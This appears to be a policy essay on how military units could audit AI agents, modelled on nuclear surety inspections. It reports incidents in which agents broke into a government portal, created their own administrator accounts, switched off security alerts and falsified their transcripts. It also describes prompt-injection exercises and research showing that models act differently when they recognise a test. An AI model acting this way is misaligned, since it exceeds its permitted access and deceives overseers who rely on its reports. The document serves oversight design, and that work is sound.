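Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI agreed, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its staff had to judge each alert without knowing what would follow, and stopping a long run for every strange event would be expensive.

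For this reason, the unit should decide in advance when an operator must stop an agent. It might require a stop whenever an agent creates an account or contacts a system outside its task. The auditor can then check whether operators know the rule and have the authority to apply it at any hour without a senior officer's approval.

Stopping an agent is sometimes the wrong choice, too. If the agent is helping to block a live attack on a network, shutting it down could let the attackers in. As in the NSI's tests of control orders, auditors could include a case where the operator should let the agent continue.

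### A live shutdown drill

In a shutdown drill, the auditor would name an agent, order the unit to stop it, and time how long that takes. The unit would choose when it was safe to interrupt the agent. The drill would use the live agent because a test on a copy wouldn't reveal whether the real one has scheduled tasks or has handed work to other agents.

Suppose the order to stop the agent comes at 10:00 and the operator closes the agent's window at 10:01. At noon a scheduled task starts the agent again, and it sends out three orders. An auditor who ended the drill at 10:01 would have recorded a success. The drill should therefore continue for at least a day, and the auditor should check that the agent's credentials no longer work and that no other copy is using them.

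OpenAI's experience suggests that this search can take more than a week. The company began to contain its agents on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down. They later found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which carried little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI had mobilized the whole company by then. An ordinary battalion would have far fewer agents to find, but it would also have far fewer people who know where to look for them.

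The drill should also show whether the unit can do its work without the agent. If the supply office no longer has anyone who can place an order by hand, its commander may hesitate to shut the agent down in a real emergency.

### An exercise with planted instructions

An agent reads emails and documents to do its work, and it can follow text in them as if it were an instruction from its user. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this prompt injection. In an audit, an opposing force would plant misleading instructions in material the agent is likely to read, perhaps to make a supply agent send spare parts to the wrong base.

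The auditors would grade the unit's whole response, just as NSI inspectors consider more than the outcome of the fight when they judge a unit's security. If the agent tries to follow the instruction but its permissions don't let it change the address, the permissions have worked. If the address changes and the sergeant catches it before approving the order, the human check has worked. If the parts ship anyway, the unit should still be able to discover the mistake, recall the parts and look for other orders with the same problem.

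The exercise should also cover shared agents. *AgentLens* notes that a malicious user can affect other users through resources they share. On a platform where staff can give an agent to colleagues the same day, a misleading document in one office could affect several others. The auditor would want to know whether anyone would warn those offices.

Such an exercise needs firm boundaries, because Anthropic's incidents also began as exercises. In one, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, malicious software that Claude published for the exercise ran on 15 real systems. Before a military exercise, the auditors should choose a fictional stock number that no real supplier will recognize and confirm that the agent can't send anything outside the exercise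 area. During the exercise, they should have someone watching who can end it.

### Can the logs reconstruct an action?

The auditor would pick an action, such as an order for 400 batteries, and ask the unit to explain it from its records. The records should show who asked for the batteries, what the agent read, which version of the model was running, who approved the order and what arrived.

Nian and colleagues show how a log can look complete and still be useless for this. A log might record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the result. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't use it to tell whether someone approved an order before the agent placed it, however many entries it has. The auditor should count such cases separately as "can't tell", because counting them as compliant would reward a unit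 for keeping poor records.

The records also have to be hard to alter. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the log has no mathematical protection for each one.
- Level 2: each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change breaks the chain.
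- Level 3: a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

Checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record needn't slow an agent down much. In one set of tests, the two steps together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

But a signed entry can still be false. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but an auditor still shouldn't rely only on a record that the agent can influence. For the 400 batteries, the auditor could compare the agent's transcript with the supply database, the supplier's invoice and the boxes on the shelf.

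According to TechInformed, the joint guidance recommends monitoring every agent operation, including prompts, tool use, memory and decisions. This produces far more text than people can read. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI's review of possible misbehavior covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

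Auditors would presumably also need AI to search a military unit's logs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends that auditors track the versions of any agents they use and evaluate those agents periodically. Otherwise, the number of violations found might fall only because a new version of the AI misses more of them. People should also read a random sample of the records the AI passed as clean.

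### How many records should an auditor read?

The arithmetic is the same as for surprise visits. If a share *p* of the records contain a violation, a random sample of *n* records misses all of them with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole number.

The last column assumes that the auditor recognizes only half of the violations in the sample.

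| Records with a violation | Records to read | If the auditor recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At five minutes a record, one person would need about five hours to read 59 records, 25 hours to read 299, and six working weeks to read 2,995. A visiting team can therefore find common violations by sampling but will struggle to find rare ones.

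The formula assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list, that each record either contains a violation or doesn't, and that the sample is small compared with the list. The auditor needs fewer records if the list is short. For example, if 4 out of 400 records contain a violation, the auditor needs 211 records instead of 299. Actions missing from the log can't be selected, so a larger sample can't make up for an incomplete log.

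Violations often cluster, for instance when one bad setting affects a single night's orders. The formula still holds if the auditor samples the whole period, but not if the auditor picks one convenient day.

A unit can have violations even if an auditor finds none in a sample of its records. If the auditor reads 299 records and correctly finds no violations, a violation rate of 1 percent or more is unlikely. But if an office's agent placed 20,000 orders in a year, almost 200 of them could still be violations.

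Anthropic's review shows how easily a random sample can miss rare events. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six that had reached the real organizations, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 2,995 runs would have had only a 12 percent chance of including any of the six. A 95 percent chance would have required a sample of about 55,400. Because Anthropic reviewed every run, it did not depend on a sample, and it had identified all three incidents by the day after the review began.

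Auditors can do much better than random sampling alone if they know which orders are riskiest. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 orders were for weapons parts. A random sample of 299 orders would include about three of them. The auditor should read all 200 and sample the rest at random.

### Expired waivers

A waiver is written permission to depart from a rule. A unit might get one to give an agent administrator access for 30 days while it moves files to a new server. Six months later, the agent might still have that access even though the move is finished.

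The Department of the Air Force's 2023 inspection rules require units to send approved waivers of those rules to the department's inspections directorate within 30 days. A similar requirement for waivers of the rules on AI agents would give auditors a list that the unit couldn't edit. For each waiver, auditors would check who accepted the risk, when the waiver expired and whether the access it gave the agent ended too. Ideally, the system would remove that access automatically on the expiry date.

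Units could easily produce perfect paperwork for this item, as nuclear units did for their reliability files. An expired waiver for the format of a report deserves a note at most. A valid waiver that a commander has renewed five times may deserve more attention, because the renewals suggest that the rule is unrealistic or that the unit can't get equipment that meets it.

### Prompt incident reports

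The auditor would compare the unit's incident reports with its alerts, its logs and what operators remember. For each serious incident, the auditor would measure how long the unit took to notice it, how long the unit then took to report it, and how long the report took to reach someone who could act.

All three were long after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes, give this sequence in Australian time:

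| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An agent researching medical spending gets into the portal and retrieves some non-public data |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it |
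| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| September 19 | The breach reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the email |

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". After a later breach, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

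A military unit could be required to send a first report within 24 hours of noticing a serious incident and correct it later. The same limit applies to notice of a failed nuclear inspection. Some early reports would be false alarms, but a false alarm usually takes the recipient only a few hours to check, while a late report can leave a vulnerability open for months.

The unit would also need a clear definition of what to report, because an auditor can't fairly fault a sergeant for not reporting something that no rule mentions. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behavior by AI. The auditor could also send a test report to the unit's reporting address and check who reads it and when.

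A lack of outside complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed.

For this item, concealing an incident should be the critical deficiency. If an incident counted against a unit that reported it promptly, people would have a reason to conceal the next one.

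### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

A nuclear weapon is a physical object, and moving or modifying it takes a crew. The NSI relies on this. An inspector who counts the weapons in a shelter on Monday can be fairly sure how many will be there on Tuesday.

Agents can multiply within minutes. OpenAI's evaluations launched tens of thousands of them, and over 50 had joined the main unauthorized message board within a few hours of its first message. It is also unclear what to count. Two soldiers who give the same model different instructions may have one agent or two, and a copy that exists for ten seconds may be gone before anyone can list it.

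Auditors could partly avoid this problem by counting accounts and permissions. An agent needs some form of access to change anything, and the systems that grant access can keep a list of those accounts and permissions. But OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, so the list also has to update in real time and trigger an alert when an entry is added.

Changes to an AI agent are also harder to notice than changes to a bomb rack. A supplier can update the model remotely overnight, or someone can give the agent a new tool from a menu, and nothing in the office looks different. An audit finding therefore applies to a particular version with particular tools. If the logs record the version for every action, a later auditor can at least see how much of the unit's work the old finding covers.

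An agent can respond differently to the same input, so passing one exercise is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a loading crew. An agent that obeys a planted instruction 10 percent of the time would pass one exercise nine times out of ten. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need 29 independent attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once. Repeating a software test 29 times takes little time, while a crew would need days to load a training bomb that many times. An agent may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting bombs.

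A unit also has much less control over an agent than over the handling of a weapon. The supplier changes the model, another office runs the platform, and a contractor may have set up the connection between them. Anthropic's mistake came from a misunderstanding between two companies, and neither could have found it by checking only its own half. Auditors would have to record which faults the unit could have prevented and report the rest to whoever can fix them.

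Some of those faults will be out of the auditors' reach as well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough outside investigation of an AI incident requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. A wing's inspectors can open a storage building because the Air Force owns it, but military auditors would need the supplier's permission to examine a commercial model this way. The Pentagon would therefore have to write that access into its contracts before an incident.

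## How would such audits have to be run to be worth trusting?

An auditor visiting the intelligence section wants to know what the captain and the agent do on an ordinary day, but both may act differently during the visit. Staff in American hospitals seemed to take more care while inspectors were there, and the captain will probably read more drafts while being watched. The agent may also change its behavior if it recognizes a test. How far the audit can be trusted also depends on who conducts it, how soon the auditors return and what happens to the unit if it fails.

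### How well do models recognize a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and OpenAI stress-tested training meant to prevent such covert behavior. Their joint work has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

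*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, used 746 records of chats and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

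The main result is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real work, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model had the highest AUROC.

This shows what models can recognize when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The scores also varied with which model had produced the real-use records. That explained about 11 percent of the variation, when ideally it would have explained none. Every judge rated records from Claude models as more like real work.

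Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognition affects its models' choices. In its staged audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test is connected to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these shares from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model:

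| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. An earlier figure of about 29 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which the online summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives, doesn't belong in the same series. It counted transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

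Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Does recognition make a model look better or worse?

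Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a staged test and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, which OpenAI cites in its account of how it tests models. The test measured whether a model respects warnings. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning contained a statement that the model was in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

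The model's guess about the purpose of the test apparently mattered most. Runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate was 22.8 percent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because a model on guard against tricks treats a genuine warning as suspect. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

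A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding one sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

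An auditor therefore can't correct a test result simply by assuming that the agent is a bit worse in reality. Suppose an agent does something wrong in a share *p* of the cases where it suspects nothing and in a share *q* of those where it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, the auditor will observe

*aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

If *p* is 10 percent and *a* is 80 percent, an agent that behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test will show an error rate of 2 percent. If it errs in 20 percent of the tests it recognizes, it will show a rate of 18 percent. Running the test 10,000 times would make either figure more precise but no closer to 10 percent.

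### Comparing tests with real work

| Method | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged test in a copy of the system | Rare or dangerous situations, repeated many times | How the agent and the staff act when nothing looks like a test |
| Random sample of real work records | Ordinary habits | Rare events, emergencies, anything nobody recorded |
| Unannounced exercise during normal work | How the staff and the agent handle a problem together | Everything outside the scenario, and harm too dangerous to stage |

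Although staged tests are the easiest to repeat, their results are the hardest to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. A military unit adds still more, because its people also affect the result.

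Tests also go out of date. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. An audit office would therefore have to keep rewriting its tests, which takes much more work than writing a checklist once.

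Real records avoid this problem because neither the captain nor the agent knew at the time which ones an auditor would pick. They also include mistakes that a test designer might never think of. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. But records can't show how a section would handle an attack that hasn't happened. An auditor also needs some other way to determine the right answer in each case.

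Auditors could check the staged tests against the records. They might find 20 real cases in which a supply agent was warned that a stock figure was unverified, and then stage 20 similar ones. If the agent ignored the warning in two of the real cases and nine of the staged ones, the staged test is a poor guide to that agent's daily work. With only 20 of each, smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

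An unannounced exercise works best when the auditors hide it in ordinary work. Suppose they plant five cases among 1,000 in a month, and the agent suspects that 80 percent of the planted cases are tests, but also 10 percent of the real ones. It would suspect about 104 cases, of which only four were tests. If the agent acted differently when it suspected a test, it would do so mostly in real work, where auditors could detect the change by checking a random sample of records.

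Staff can accidentally reveal the audit to the agent. A sergeant might type "inspectors are here this week, so double-check everything", or the agent might read the announcement of the visit in the unit's email. Judging by peralice's result, one such sentence could make an agent look much more careful than it normally is. Auditors should search the agent's instructions and incoming material for any mention of the audit. They can also run the same task with and without such a sentence. If the agent behaves very differently, they should give less weight to the staged tests and more to the records.

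Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. A unit commander could likewise be required to state, for example, that no order above $5,000 goes out unless a person has read it. Auditors would then search the records for a counterexample, plant a faulty order in the queue, and test in a copy of the system whether the agent can place an order by itself. The claim should be specific enough for one counterexample to disprove it, because a vague promise of "human oversight" is almost impossible to disprove.

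### Who should do the inspecting?

| Inspectors | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's higher command | Can order the unit to fix faults, knows its mission | A failure reflects on the command itself |
| A central military team | Sees many units, can build up specialists | Knows less about each unit's work, may be close to the people who build the agents |
| A testing office | Knows how to design realistic tests | More used to judging systems than daily habits |
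| Outsiders with clearances | Don't depend on the chain of command for promotion | Need access, money and permission to publish |

In the nuclear system, the higher command's inspectors assign the grade, and two other agencies watch them do it. A higher command would probably have too few specialists to design tests for AI agents or search their logs by itself. A sensible arrangement would have the command's inspector general lead the visit and enforce the result, while a central team supplied the specialists and test cases. That team shouldn't include people who build agents for the units it audits.

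This still leaves military officers judging other military officers. Outsiders could separately rate a few units a year to give senior officials a second opinion. Recent agreements between AI companies and their evaluators show how much the terms of such an arrangement matter.

### What have the AI companies agreed to?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. By mid-October it had also started giving such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer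 data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and an evaluator at the lowest level does a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms.

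OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and the company's monitoring.
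- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for Apollo are narrower than the September promise suggested. Its six researchers will stay for four months and may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief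 executive Sam Altman pledged.

A military unit shouldn't have this much control over its auditors. If the intelligence section's commander chose whom the auditors could interview, they might never meet the lieutenant who thinks nobody reads the drafts. The auditors' right to describe what they couldn't examine is worth copying, though. Some material in a military audit will have to stay secret, and officials who read the report should know how much of the unit the auditors never saw.

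The size of these teams is another weakness. Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. The Air Force used to send more than ten times as many inspectors to a single wing, though only for about a week. A small team that stays for months can learn how an organization really works but can't look at everything.

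Even so, a published second opinion can be valuable. METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, used METR's estimate to dispute that. The estimate was for a different, somewhat stronger model, so it doesn't settle the question. But without METR's report, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own judgment.

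### Who pays the outsiders?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

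The Pentagon would face the same difficulty. Many firms with cleared staff also sell it software or advice, and a firm that hopes to build a unit's next agent has a reason to judge the current one leniently. The Pentagon could pay auditors from a central budget instead of the unit's, and bar them for some years from selling agents to the units they inspect. The ban would shrink an already small pool of candidates, so the Pentagon might have to pay for more people to get clearances.

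The White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't fill the gap. In it, six companies promised to have an independent external auditor assess their controls. On December 3 the White House said they had agreed to hire one by December 31, 2026, and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that deployers might not adopt it, even though it is presented as representing those who deploy advanced models as well as those who train them.

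State law is firmer. Illinois requires safety audits of AI developers, which are due to become annual from 2028, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The Pentagon may learn something about a supplier from these audits, but not how a unit uses its AI agents, such as whether a sergeant reads the orders.

### How often should auditors return?

Suppose auditors visit a unit every 18 months and the supplier replaces its model every three months. The auditors examine version 1, and version 7 arrives just before their next visit. They have examined only one of the six versions used between visits, so their findings about the agent describe the one in use for only one-sixth of that time. Yearly audits would raise this only to a quarter.

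Three months is a realistic interval. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A military platform may adopt new versions more slowly, but it can't stay on an old one indefinitely if the supplier stops supporting it.

A new version can be better overall and still worse for a particular unit. According to OpenAI's card, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A supply sergeant who relies on the agent's daily summary might not learn that a part is out of stock. If each replacement is equally likely to introduce such a fault, and nobody notices before the next visit, the fault will last seven and a half months on average.

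Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a company's finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. In a military unit, those procedures and controls can change at any time.

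The obvious remedy is to check the unit whenever something important changes.

| Change | Who would notice first | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The platform's managers | Rerun the standard tests, then sample more of the agent's work for two weeks |
| New tool or connection | The network's managers | Test the agent's limits before it uses the tool in real work |
| Wider permission | The office that grants access | Confirm the reason and the end date, review the first 50 actions |
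| Serious incident | The unit, a monitoring tool or the victim | Send a small team within days |

Whenever possible, someone other than the unit should give notice of changes. A unit that had to report its own changes would have a reason to overlook some of them or describe a large change as a small one.

Triggered checks could easily become a burden. If 500 units each needed five auditors for a week once a year, and an auditor could spend 40 weeks a year on visits, the military would need about 63 auditors. If new versions came out four times a year and each required a full visit, it would need 250. Units would also spend much of their time preparing for inspectors, as nuclear wings did by 2010.

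But most of this work doesn't need a visit. If 500 units use the same model on the same platform, a central team can test the new version once for all of them. Each unit then only has to check what is specific to it, such as its own instructions and the documents its agent reads. The central team could also hold a new version back from the riskiest agents until the tests are finished.

Triggers can't replace a regular cycle, because some of the worst changes don't trigger anything. If the captain gradually stops reading the drafts, no setting changes. Annual visits to units with dangerous agents, plus some random visits, seem a reasonable start. Units whose agents only answer questions about dress rules could go much longer between visits.

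### What should happen after a failure?

Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The same would be true of an audit that ended in a report nobody had to act on. But a nuclear-style loss of certification would be too blunt for most faults, and permissions are easier to adjust than a bomber wing's mission. Commanders would have at least four options:

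- A retest suits a fault that the unit can fix quickly, such as an operator who didn't know how to stop the agent. Auditors should use new cases, because staff could memorize the old ones.
- Narrower permissions suit an agent that can do more than it needs to. A supply agent might go on drafting orders but lose the ability to place them.
- Supervised use suits an agent whose work is useful but unreliable. A person approves every action until the error rate falls.
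- Loss of certification suits a unit that can't control a dangerous agent or has hidden serious incidents. The unit then has to stop using its agents until it passes a full audit.

Supervised use works only if the supervisors have enough time to check the agent's orders. If an agent places 200 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, one person needs almost seven hours a day to check them all. The unit would soon be back to approving orders in batches. A supervisor with one hour to spare each day can check 30 orders, so the agent should place no more than 30 a day.

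Unlike a loading crew, software can also be restored to an earlier version. If a new version caused the failure, the unit could go back to the previous one within hours, provided the supplier still offers it. The Pentagon could require suppliers to keep old versions available as a condition of their contracts. However, the old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixed.

### Can a unit really stop using its agents?

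A unit may no longer be able to work without its AI agents. Suppose a section does a cyber task four times a week, using the agent that reportedly cut the task from 100 hours to 15. The section needs 60 hours of work a week with the agent, or one and a half full-time people, and 400 hours without it, or ten people. If its commander has moved all but three people to other jobs, the section could do the task only once a week after losing the agent.

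If a unit that depended on an AI agent lost its certification, its commander would ask for an exception and would probably get one. Auditors would know this and might hesitate to fail the unit. The threat of losing certification would then have little effect when the unit's dependence made a fault in the agent most harmful.

There is a reasonable case for letting such a unit continue. If the agent defends a network, stopping it for a month might do more damage than the fault the auditors found. Nuclear wings have failed inspections and stayed certified, and no disaster followed in the cases that became public. But the Air Force could give a failed wing extra training and specialists while it kept working, whereas a section that depends on its agent can't work while someone repairs the agent.

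Units are better off limiting their dependence on agents before a failure. The commander could name the tasks that must continue without agents, state how many people they take, and have the section do them by hand for one day each quarter. In the example above, if one of the four weekly tasks is essential, the section needs to keep at least three trained people. This gives up some of the savings that made the agent attractive, but units could skip it for work that can wait.

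A fault shared by many units is harder to deal with, because the military can't suspend hundreds of them at once. GenAI.mil offers models from three suppliers, so in principle a unit could switch. But instructions written for one model may not work the same way with another, and switching would require new tests. So the platform's managers would have to test a replacement regularly, before anyone needed it.

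### How can auditors protect honest reporting?

Auditors will learn about many problems only if somebody tells them. Speaking up is hard for people who expect to suffer for it, or who expect their unit to lose a tool it depends on.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who are unsure why the three were fired will probably say less to evaluators either way.

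Secrecy rules are much stricter in a military unit, so the uncertainty could be worse. A sergeant may not know whether showing an auditor a classified prompt is a duty or an offense. A written order before each audit could settle this by stating what the auditors are cleared to see and that anyone in the unit may show it to them. METR has asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff, and military auditors should be allowed them too. The auditors should choose whom to interview themselves, and interview enough people that a commander can't easily work out who said what.

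The penalties also have to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a unit that reports an incident suffers a cost *R*. If it hides the incident, there is a chance *d* that auditors find out and impose a cost *C*. A unit that cares only about its own costs will report when

*R* < *d* × *C*.

If auditors discover one hidden incident in five and an honest report brings two weeks of supervised use, the penalty for a discovered cover-up must be worse than ten weeks of supervised use to deter hiding. The military can increase that penalty, but very harsh penalties may make people who have already hidden an incident even less willing to admit it. Reducing the consequences of reporting is usually better, so neither a promptly reported incident nor the extra visit that follows should count against the unit's grade.

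*R* can't always be zero. If an agent has deleted the wrong files, somebody has to take away its access to the rest, even if the unit reported the mistake honestly. The unit will see this as a punishment whatever the rules call it. Auditors can at least restrict only the permission that caused the harm and restore it as soon as the fix works. A sergeant who approved the deletion without looking may face a bad evaluation even if the unit's grade is safe, so the commander would have to promise that an honest mistake reported within a day won't appear in the evaluation.
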